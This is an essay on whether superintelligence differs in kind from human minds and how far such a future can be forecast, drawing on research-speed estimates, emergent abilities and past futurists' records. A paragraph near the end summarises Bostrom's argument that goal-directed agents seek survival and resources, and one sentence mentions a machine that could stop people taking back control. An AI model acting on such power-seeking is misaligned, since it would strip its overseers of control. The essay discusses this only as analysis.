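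More effort doesn't bring proportionally more progress, because discoveries become harder as people use up the easy ones, and researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. After allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade, nearly doubling every year. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

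The main objection is that much research consists of waiting. Greater intelligence doesn't make cells in a dish grow faster, and a trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years. By Amdahl's law, research can become ten times faster only if the steps that can't be sped up now take no more than a tenth of the total time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics and computer science involve little waiting, and that simulations could replace some experiments elsewhere. AI researchers could also spend the equivalent of millions of years choosing the most informative experiments, then run many of them at once. To be cautious, they raise the required growth in AI effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, still far below the growth they expect. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

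But allowing an extra factor of ten assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing experiments. If experiments are a weak link, it can do so only up to a point. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that overall progress is an average across fields, so it could be very fast even if medicine and particle physics stood still. This is true, but a century of progress in mathematics in ten years would feel nothing like the changes of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. Their list for that century includes penicillin, jet aircraft and synthetic fertiliser, all of which people had to make and test.

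### Kokotajlo's slow observer

Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, expects millions, and eventually trillions, of AIs that think and act at least 100 times faster than people. In an online comment, he compares an ordinary person's life among them to living in England from 1520 to 2020 while experiencing time 100 times more slowly than everyone else, so that the 500 years feel like five.

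In the observer's first year, England breaks with Rome in February and changes its official religion twice more by the end of May. The Spanish Armada sails against England in September. Yet in December he still reads by candlelight and travels by horse, as he did in January. In his fourth year, railways arrive in January, the telegraph in March, the telephone in July and electric light in August. By the end of that year he has moved from a farm to a factory and lost several friends in the First World War.

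The people around him are 100 times faster than he is in both the first year and the fourth, but this hardly affects his daily life in the first and changes nearly everything in the fourth. The hundred-fold gap therefore can't be the whole explanation. It also matters what the faster people are able to invent, and the English of 1550 weren't close to inventing a railway.

The comparison understates his difficulty in one way. A 60-year life would pass in about seven months of the observer's time. A three-second greeting would last 0.03 seconds, too short for him to make out a word, and whenever he slept for eight hours he would miss more than a month. He could understand a railway if somebody explained it, but nobody could talk slowly enough, so he would be unable to navigate a world he was capable of understanding.

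In another way, it exaggerates the speed of change. Everything else in his England moves 100 times faster too, so he sees a harvest every four days. AIs would have to wait a year for a harvest, as we do. Kokotajlo says they would act as well as think at 100 times human speed, but physical work at that speed would require robots that move and build as quickly.

### What a hundred copies can do

*The Renaissance FOOM*, an essay that borrows Kokotajlo's idea, imagines the years 1340 to 2020 squeezed into five, but its lesson is about the number of people involved rather than speed. ("FOOM" is slang for a sudden explosion of intelligence.) When a book-hunter rediscovered Lucretius's Roman poem about atoms, only about two dozen people could read it. Printing, translations and footnotes raised that to about 30,000, including medical students who wondered whether diseases might work in a similar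 way. The essay calls this a phase change in collective intelligence, because people were better connected, though their brains had not improved. Its path from those students to germ theory is speculative, but it's hard to doubt that better-connected people discovered more.

A hundred copies of one mind would gain less than this suggests. *Superintelligence 5*, notes from a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, compares ten people with one person who thinks ten times faster. The fast person can find a fact online in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would be only a little quicker than one. A hundred copies could mark a hundred exam papers at once, but they couldn't finish a proof any sooner if each line depended on the one before.

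A hundred copies of a good engineer would also fall far short of Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, such a system must vastly outperform any current one across many very general domains. A hundred copies would make a capable small firm, and many companies already employ tens of thousands of people.

Adding more minds has had discouraging results in science. One participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion used four lists of major advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. By his estimate, the number of scientists grew about as much, so the total number of advances stayed roughly constant. He blames poor organisation, since nobody can read more than a tiny share of what scientists now publish.

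A physicist in the same discussion thinks the easy discoveries were made first. The earliest experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, needed a flake and a few wires. Within several years, a publishable experiment required stacking clean layers of different materials and destroying the surface underneath. Both explanations may be partly right, but people who compile such lists may also tend to choose a similar number of highlights from each period.

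A hospital that wants a hundred surgeons has to train each of them for more than a decade, whereas a company that trains one AI model can run a hundred copies the same day. People also can't pool their raw experience, as the writer Venkatesh Rao points out. Readers of his essay get his conclusions, with all his limits, but can't add his life's data to their own. Developers could train a model on a year of records from all hundred copies, so that each copy started the next year with a hundred years of experience. Copying can therefore make a workforce different in kind, even if each worker is ordinary.

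The copies would also share their mistakes. Suppose that 101 advisers vote on yes-or-no questions and each is right 60% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single adviser. Kokotajlo said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if a few companies each ran a million copies of one to three models, about ten minds would be deciding almost everything.

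### The argument from chimpanzees

It is not obvious what a hundred-fold gain in the quality of intelligence would be. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines the idea only as being "qualitatively much more intelligent" than a typical human mind, and gives no unit. Even people who expect superintelligence accept this difficulty. If Anyone Builds It's *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* agrees that intelligence is not a simple scalar, but adds that there are still levels AI hasn't reached.

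The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, goes further. He thinks "intelligence" is just our name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it. If he is right, Urban's phrase "1 billion times smarter" has no definite meaning.

The argument from chimpanzees doesn't require a unit for measuring intelligence. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago. The two species' DNA differs by a little over 1% where it can be lined up letter by letter. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, with much the same parts. Yet there are more than eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, whose survival now depends largely on what people decide. Bostrom makes the same point about gorillas. If a modest biological change had such large effects,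 another might too, and human survival would then depend largely on the decisions of something more intelligent.

Culture may explain most of the difference in results. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time people with brains like ours had no farms, cities or writing. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared two-year-old children with chimpanzees and orangutans on a series of tests. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but far better on social problems, such as copying a solution that somebody had shown them.

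Burke and Wills's expedition in Australia shows how little intelligence can do without the right culture. In 1861 the explorers Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills starved at Cooper Creek, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They ate the same nardoo fern as the Yandruwandha but apparently didn't know how to prepare it safely. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

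Bostrom answers that even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills far beyond any chimpanzee's, so membership of a huge society can't explain everything. That is true, but such bands also inherit what thousands of earlier people learned. A modest change in the brain probably made it possible to accumulate culture, and that accumulation then produced most of our advantage over chimpanzees. AI models already learn from nearly everything people have written, so they might not get a second gain of that kind. If they did, it would have to come from some ability we don't have.

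### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks there can be no such ability. He agrees that a leap separates people from apes. In "Creative Blocks", an essay that *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* discusses, he writes that humans have a qualitatively different ability and that the instructions for it must lie in our few genetic differences from chimpanzees. But he believes this leap made people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain, which leaves no further leap for a machine to make.

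A simple computer can run any program that a more powerful one can, if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch says the same is true of brains, so our hardware limits us only in speed and memory, and we can increase both. Pencil and paper add memory, and computers add speed as well.

Some ideas might remain beyond us even with unlimited help. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our understanding, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if the problem is speed or memory, machines can fix it. If it isn't, he says, Rees is claiming that part of the world can't be explained at all, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

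In *David Deutsch*, an interview for his podcast, Patel asks whether even all humans are universal explainers. By his figures, more than a fifth of American adults can't total a bank deposit slip, so he doubts that they could all learn quantum computing. Deutsch answers that, except in people with brain damage, the obstacle is what people have learned and what they care about. He gives the example of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to study.

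Patel objects that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that biology matters a lot. Deutsch replies that adults might treat both twins alike because of some unmeasured trait. Patel's argument is stronger, because Deutsch can't say what the trait is. But it doesn't refute universality, since people could differ greatly in how fast they learn without differing in what they could eventually understand.

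A more serious problem is that people can carry out a computation without understanding it. In 2016 Marijn Heule and two colleagues used a supercomputer to show that every way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue leaves some a, b and c of the same colour satisfying a² + b² = c². Computers can check every step of the 200-terabyte proof, but it doesn't show people why the limit is 7,825. Deutsch could reply that somebody may yet find a short explanation. But there is no guarantee that one exists, and an explanation that fits only in a much larger mind wouldn't be supernatural.

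Deutsch is right that a clerk with enough time could in principle do a language model's computation by hand, but "enough time" here is far longer than a human life. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a language model does at least 100 billion arithmetic operations for each token. At Nordhaus's speeds for sums done by hand, a clerk working without sleep would need about 138,000 years to produce one token.

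Adding hardware to the brain might solve this, but it would change the person. One commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* accepts that a slowly upgraded version of himself could understand anything. But he doubts that this later self could explain it to him now, just as he couldn't explain to his kindergarten self why one branch of algebra matters for semiconductors. So even if Deutsch is right, a future can be inexplicable to an ordinary visitor, because someone who could understand it after an upgrade may not be able to learn it soon.

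The chimpanzee argument and Deutsch's both start from the same leap, but they differ on whether there could be another. One example is little evidence for either view. Humans could be wrong to think they are universal explainers, as a chimpanzee would be, but Deutsch could fairly reply that no chimpanzee has ever made that claim.

### Sudden abilities in language models

We can look for smaller leaps in language models. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained with 100,000 to a million times as much effective computation as GPT-2, which came out about four years earlier. The figure counts better training methods as well as more computing power, and its upper end equals a hundred-fold gain repeated three times. GPT-2 wrote grammatical text that meant very little, while GPT-4 could answer questions about science, law and history.

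In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost no sums right on one arithmetic test until training passed about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then their scores rose steeply. Wei's group cited Anderson's *More Is Different* as an inspiration.

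A year later Rylan Schaeffer and two Stanford colleagues published *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which traced many of the jumps to the scoring. In a large public collection of tests, they found that over 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, which give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored GPT-3's sums by how many symbols were wrong, the improvement looked smooth. They also made jumps appear in image models by choosing a harsh enough score.

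Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its chance of success on each step is p. If mistakes are independent, its chance of completing the task is p^10. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.98 increases that chance from 11% to 82%.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Longest task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% | Practically 0 | 3 steps |
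| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 0.98 | 82% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 0.998 | 98% | 82% | 346 steps |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 98% cuts the error rate tenfold, from 20% to 2%. Another tenfold cut, to 0.2%, raises success on ten-step tasks from 82% to 98%, but on 100-step tasks from 13% to 82%. Someone who tested only 100-step tasks would see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump, even though the accuracy of each step had improved steadily.

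Wei replied that all-or-nothing scores are often the right ones. If you ask for 15 + 23, you want 38, and 37 is not much better than a wild guess. He has a point, because a program with one wrong line may not run. A gradual underlying change can still produce a real jump for the person who needs the whole task done, which in Adler's terms would be a superficial difference in kind.

Later evidence from longer tasks partly supports this view. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord found that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. With that constant failure rate and the time horizons METR measured, GPT-4 would essentially never finish a four-hour task, while Claude Opus 4.6 would finish it 79% of the time.

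However, the assumption that mistakes are independent is too simple. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a long chain of easy steps that involved looking up numbers and keeping a running total. Accuracy on each step fell as the chain grew longer, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but training them to reason before answering did. Nobody could have predicted that change of method by extrapolating the accuracy of single steps.

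Some jumps may also remain when tests give partial credit. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that, on some tests scored this way, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues suggested that random variation between training runs could also produce apparent jumps. They trained small models of the same size many times from different random starting points, and some runs learned a task well while others barely learned it. Larger models succeeded in a larger share of runs. A researcher who trained only one model of each size might therefore see a sudden jump even though the chance of success had risen gradually.

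David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that a jump in a model's score isn't enough to show emergence in Anderson's sense. Researchers would also need to find that the model had developed a simpler internal method for handling the problem. A model that has memorised a million sums and one that has learned to carry digits might get the same score on a test of short sums. Only the second would have developed a simpler method, and researchers would have to look inside the model to find it.

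## What can be predicted across a large gap

Researchers can't always predict what a slightly larger language model will do, so predicting a world shaped by superintelligence may seem hopeless. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that the creation of minds greater than ours will be a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

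Vinge says that people solve problems far faster than natural selection because they can imagine the results of an action without taking it. A greater mind would do this faster still, and it could design an even greater mind. He thinks science-fiction writers were the first to notice how hard this makes prediction. They had once set their most fantastic stories millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now led them to an unknowable future within decades.

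He doesn't think speed is the main reason. Like Bostrom, he separates faster minds from better ones. He thinks a better mind would differ from ours as ours differs from a dog's, and he doubts that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight.

Yet Vinge makes many predictions about the world beyond this point. He expects minds that exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and that copy and merge parts of themselves. He argues that a mind of fixed size couldn't live for thousands of years without starting to repeat itself. He also thinks no law could stop the change, because any country that banned an advance in automation would lose out to one that didn't. He could be wrong about all of this, but he couldn't have predicted any of it if he had discarded every model. He keeps the ones he expects to remain true, such as his model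 of how competition works.

### Predicting a stronger chess player

A weaker player can easily predict who will win a game against Magnus Carlsen, but can't always predict his next move, because anyone who could do that could play as well as he does.

Chess ratings even give the odds. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

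E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In chess's Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 0.91 per game. An 800-point lead, roughly the gap between Carlsen and a strong club player, raises that to 0.99, or odds of 100 to 1. As the gap grows, the weaker player finds it harder to predict the stronger player's moves, but the result becomes easier to predict.

We can predict that a much stronger chess player will win because both players want to win, the rules are fixed and their ratings summarise many earlier games. Nobody has a rating for a superintelligence, and "it will win" means little unless we know what it is trying to do. Magnus Carlsen, for example, might lose on purpose to a small child. Resources matter too, since even a perfect player with only a king and pawns would lose to a competent player with a full set.

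A beginner can sometimes predict a grandmaster's exact move. If the grandmaster is in check and has only one legal move, he will play it or resign. Vinge is right that we generally can't foresee the detailed choices of a greater mind, but we may be able to foresee some results, and some choices that the rules force on it.

### Watkins's list for 2000

In December 1900 John Elfreth Watkins, Jr., a civil engineer, published a list of predictions for the next hundred years in *Ladies' Home Journal*. According to Open Culture's *In 1900, Ladies' Home Journal Publishes 28 Predictions for the Year 2000* (2013), he claimed to have surveyed "the most learned and conservative minds in America". Mental Floss' *Fact Check* points out that he didn't name any of them.

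Some of the predictions on the list are impressive. Watkins (1900), in *What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years*, wrote that doctors would use invisible rays to see and photograph a living heart. Rose (2007), in *The next (last) 100 Years*, quotes his prediction that people would telegraph photographs from any distance, such as from a battle in China. Work on both technologies had begun by 1900. Wilhelm Röntgen had discovered X-rays in 1895, and inventors had already sent simple pictures by wire.

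Watkins also expected people to exterminate rats and mice, and electric ships to go from New York to Liverpool in two days. The record for a passenger liner, set in 1952, is about three and a half days. He thought air-ships would never compete with surface vessels for passengers, but airliners now cross in about seven hours. He was right that armies and navies would use air-ships as deadly weapons.

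His political predictions were worse. The Long Now Foundation reproduces his prediction that Nicaragua would ask to join the United States once the great canal was finished, and that Mexico would be next. The canal was built through Panama, and neither Nicaragua nor Mexico asked to join. He also expected 350 to 500 million people in America and its possessions, and there were about 285 million in 2000.

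The Saturday Evening Post's *The Predictor Who Got It Right (Mostly)* gives a favourable account of his predictions, but nobody can score them reliably because writers count 25, 26, 28 or 29 of them, and most contain several claims. The one about air-ships could count as a hit, a miss or one of each.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The forecasts of Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, are easier to score. Their 1967 book *The Year 2000* lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002) had a panel grade these forecasts in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*

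In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts rated forecasts by Kahn and Wiener from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the pair had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The best included cheap worldwide communication and widespread business use of computers. The worst included months of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

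About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, but no other field did better than about 50%. Albright's explanation is that computing was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. He advises looking for similar trends today.

Kay reaches a compatible conclusion from the same book. Someone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change forward would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. Kahn and Wiener could correctly predict that businesses would use computers everywhere without knowing how cheap computers would become.

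But they were badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts, about twice the 45% that came true. Muehlhauser adds that it's hard to judge how good 45% is, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 what they expected, and many of the forecasts were vague.

Kahn and Wiener were more careful about complete pictures of the future. They warned that a projection without surprises could be the most likely of a thousand possibilities and still have less than a 1% chance of coming true. A detailed scenario becomes less likely with each assumption it depends on.

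### How graders change the score

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, examines the records of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein as forecasters. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. He commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to search about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and grade them. These are the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead.

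| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous ones | Share right, counting those as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky concludes that the three were mediocre as a group but far from clueless. He is most impressed by Asimov, who got nearly half of his hardest predictions right. Heinlein got only one of his 17 hard ones right.

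The software engineer Dan Luu is much less impressed by futurists. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and the most accurate of those he could score, Patrick Dixon, was right 10% of the time. Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, on a list of predictions that one of his business partners had cited as showing 86% accuracy.

Part of the difference comes from the people they chose, and part from Luu's stricter marking. Luu counts a near miss as a miss, and he doesn't score a statement that something "may well" happen, because nothing could prove it wrong. Arb had marked one such statement, about computers and creativity, as unambiguously right.

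The number of predictions counted as true also depends on how the grades are combined. Volunteers marked 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. A reader of Luu's essay recalculated the results using different ways of combining the grades, and got totals of 3, 6, 8 and 14 true predictions.

Arb's marking was sometimes strict. One of Karnofsky's readers objected that Arb had marked as wrong Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model regrade one of Asimov's articles. It agreed with Arb on seven of the ten predictions that both had found, but generally marked more harshly.

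Luu finds that the better forecasters knew their subjects in detail and studied their own mistakes. In 2004 the programmer Steve Yegge predicted where computing would go, mostly over the next five to ten years, and Luu judges about 50% of his predictions correct. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, largely by betting against people who expected dramatic change. As Luu says, someone using that method won't predict a big change until it is already very likely.

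### Devices, quantities, dates and social effects

Karnofsky's figures also let readers separate predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about its effects on the economy or culture.

| Writer | Right about technology itself | Right about its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
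| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three did better on technology than on its effects, so the pattern probably doesn't come from one writer's habits. (These figures leave out the ambiguous cases.)

Even the predictions about devices were mixed. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read passages from books. He also thought that ground vehicles would increasingly float a foot or two above the road.

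Quantities are easier to predict when they change slowly. In 1958 United Nations demographers projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. New markets are much harder to forecast. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives computers and mobile phones as examples of underestimated technologies. According to a much-repeated story, consultants in the early 1980s told AT&T to expect about 900,000 mobile-phone users by 2000. The United States alone had around 100 million, so the forecast was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

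The accuracy of a predicted date depends on whether the trend behind it continues. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. Chess programs had been improving steadily for decades. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would rise by more than a year every year. Luu points out that Kurzweil assumed it was already rising by almost half a year annually, when the real gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

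Social effects are hard to predict because people choose what to do with a technology. Mack notes in *Is specific technological progress predictable?* that different societies can use the same invention in different ways. Kahn and Wiener expected automated grocery stores, which Kay says are technically feasible but unwanted. Clarke did better in 1964, when he wrote that in perhaps fifty years people might be able to run a business from Tahiti or Bali as well as they could from London.

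### Clarke's failures of nerve and imagination

In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke gives two reasons why experts get the future wrong. One is a "failure of nerve", in which someone has all the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. The other is a "failure of imagination", in which the vital facts are still unknown and the forecaster doesn't allow for them.

His examples of failed nerve include the chemist Alexander Bickerton, who argued in 1926 that nobody could send a projectile to the Moon. Bickerton reasoned that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500. Both figures are about right, but a rocket doesn't have to lift all its fuel that far, because it burns most of the fuel near the ground and leaves the exhaust behind. Bickerton could have worked that out from what engineers already knew.

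The physicist Ernest Rutherford is one of Clarke's examples of failed imagination. Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms, and Fermi's reactor started up five years after Rutherford died. When Rutherford made his judgement, nobody had yet discovered that uranium atoms can split.

Clarke also lists inventions that people had expected for centuries, such as flying machines and submarines, and others that nobody expected, such as X-rays, photography and sound recording. It is hard to find anyone before the nineteenth century who seriously planned to record a voice and replay it. The schoolteacher's phone depends heavily on the unexpected inventions.

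The failures of nerve and imagination that Clarke described both lead people to expect too little, but many of the errors that Albright's panel and Luu found came from expecting too much. Clarke made that mistake too. In 1960 he imagined that huge factories powered by nuclear fusion would extract metals from the sea, perhaps before 2000, but fusion power stations still don't exist.

### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

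Perhaps the most common error in long-range forecasting is to predict one change and assume everything else will stay the same. Watkins wrote that a husband in the middle of the Atlantic would be able to talk by wireless telephone to his wife in her boudoir in Chicago. He was right about the telephone, but it didn't occur to him that wives might travel on business too.

Dixon, the best of Luu's futurists, was roughly right that phone lines would become much cheaper. He concluded that homes would have many lines, although he also expected mobile phones to spread faster than they did. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Population kept growing quickly, but farmers also began planting much higher-yielding wheat and rice.

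If ten features of a society can each change or stay the same, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations. A forecaster who changes one feature at a time considers only ten of them.

The historian Ian Morris told 80,000 Hours that when he watched *Star Trek* as a boy in the 1960s, he realised that its crew lived in the same world as the people who made television in Los Angeles, except on a starship. A white man was in charge, and a Black woman in effect answered his phone. Morris thinks it staggeringly unlikely that people could travel between the stars and otherwise stay the same.

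*Star Trek* may be weak evidence of what its writers expected, because a television series has to make sense to its audience. But people make the same error in real plans. In 2026 the researcher Michael Dickens criticised animal-welfare campaigners who expect advanced AI to work out how to make cheap cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, and then expect farm lobbies to get it banned as they do now. He argues that an AI able to do any intellectual work would also be a better campaigner and policy expert than any person, so it would change politics as well as research. He sees no reason to think the political forces of 2026 would survive that change.

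Dickens is right that a forecaster needs a reason to assume politics will stay the same, but sometimes there is one. A legislature could keep a ban for years after the research is finished, for the same reasons that other bottlenecks last, and a campaigner might reasonably plan for those years. Dickens thinks only two futures are plausible, one in which AI progress slows down and one in which superintelligence makes the world radically strange. A third, in which machines do excellent research while people still control the law, seems possible for at least a while.

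A more practical reply, in the comments on Dickens's post, is that if AI makes the distant future too unpredictable to plan for, campaigners might do best to choose ordinary work that produces results soon. Dickens accepts that this argument has some merit. He mainly objects to plans that assume AI will revolutionise laboratory research but have no effect on anything else.

### Claims that survive a large gap

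A prediction can hold across a large gap in technology if it depends on something that better technology doesn't change. Physical limits are the clearest case, at least if Carroll is right about how well physicists know the laws behind everyday life. Light takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, depending on where the planets are. Someone on Earth who calls a friend on Mars in 2200 will therefore wait at least six minutes for an answer, even if phones have improved another trillion-fold.

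Conserved quantities such as energy also set limits. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth receives about 174,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would match all that sunlight after

ln(174,000 / 20) / ln(1.023) ≈ 400 years

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, so growth at that rate on Earth has to stop within a few centuries, however the power is generated. This forecast is fairly safe across a gap of nearly 10,000-fold, but it can't be used to predict whether people will stop by using less energy, by moving industry into space or in some worse way.

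We can also predict some of what an agent will need if we know its aims. A general in 1800 had to feed his soldiers, and anyone who commands robots in 2200 will have to power them. Bostrom argues that nearly any agent with a long-term goal will find it useful to survive, gather resources and learn about the world. This is like predicting that Carlsen will protect his king without knowing which moves he'll use. The argument is weaker for an agent with a small, finite goal. A machine whose only goal is to add up one column of figures and then switch itself off has little reason to gather resources.

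Predictions about particular products, institutions and tastes are rarely right, because these depend on many choices that people haven't made yet. Someone in 1900 could have predicted that people would still want to talk to friends far away, but couldn't have predicted that many would prefer typing to speaking. Kahn and Wiener thought planners could look much further ahead for city growth or pollution than for international relations. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Luu quotes, found that experts' political forecasts were little better than chance once they reached five years ahead.

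### Planning for a future that nobody can describe

Kahn and Wiener proposed building more flexibility into systems and programmes as a partial answer to uncertainty, so that policy-makers could deal with whatever happened. The flexible choice can be worth making even when it looks more expensive.

Suppose a town needs a school. It can build one now for £10 million that would last 40 years, or rent rooms for £400,000 a year, which would come to £16 million over the same period. But suppose there is a 50% chance that in ten years so many children will learn in some other way that the town no longer needs the building. If the town rents for ten years and then builds only if it still needs the building, its expected cost is £4 million + 0.5 × £10 million = £9 million. Ignoring interest and changes in building costs, waiting is cheaper than building now whenever the chance that the school becomes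 useless is above 40%.

Irreversible choices deserve the most caution. A town can sell a school it doesn't need, but nobody can bring back an extinct species or take back control from a machine that can prevent it. Keeping every option open also has a drawback, because some goals, such as becoming an electrician, require committing to one option.

Conditional plans are often better than a single forecast. An animal-welfare group could decide to fight bans on cultivated meat for as long as elected legislators make the law, and to switch to influencing how developers train AI systems if those systems begin to make policy. It would need to agree in advance on what would signal the change. Vinge, for example, expected machines to take over steadily higher-level jobs before the Singularity. If it wasn't coming, he expected computer hardware to stop improving because engineers couldn't automate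 the increasingly complex work of designing it.

Simple arithmetic gives some support to the reply that Dickens half accepts. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the world changes so much that a project no longer matters. A project that takes three years to produce benefits has a 73% chance of still mattering by then (0.9^3), and one that takes twenty has a 12% chance (0.9^20). The slower project would need to do about six times as much good to be equally worthwhile. But this discount doesn't apply to work that affects how the change turns out, such as making AI systems safe, because that work could matter most if the change comes.

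The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 about when AI will outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work. Their median date was 2050, assuming it happens this century. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the "first general AI system", under a looser definition, in 2032. Some people expect faster progress. Jack Clark of Anthropic, for example, said in May that there was a roughly 60% chance that an AI will build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

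An apprentice who starts a four-year plumbing course in 2026 will qualify in 2030, after Clark's date and long before the expert panel's. If she is unsure which date to believe, she might choose a course that gives her a useful certificate after two years, so she can decide then whether to stay.
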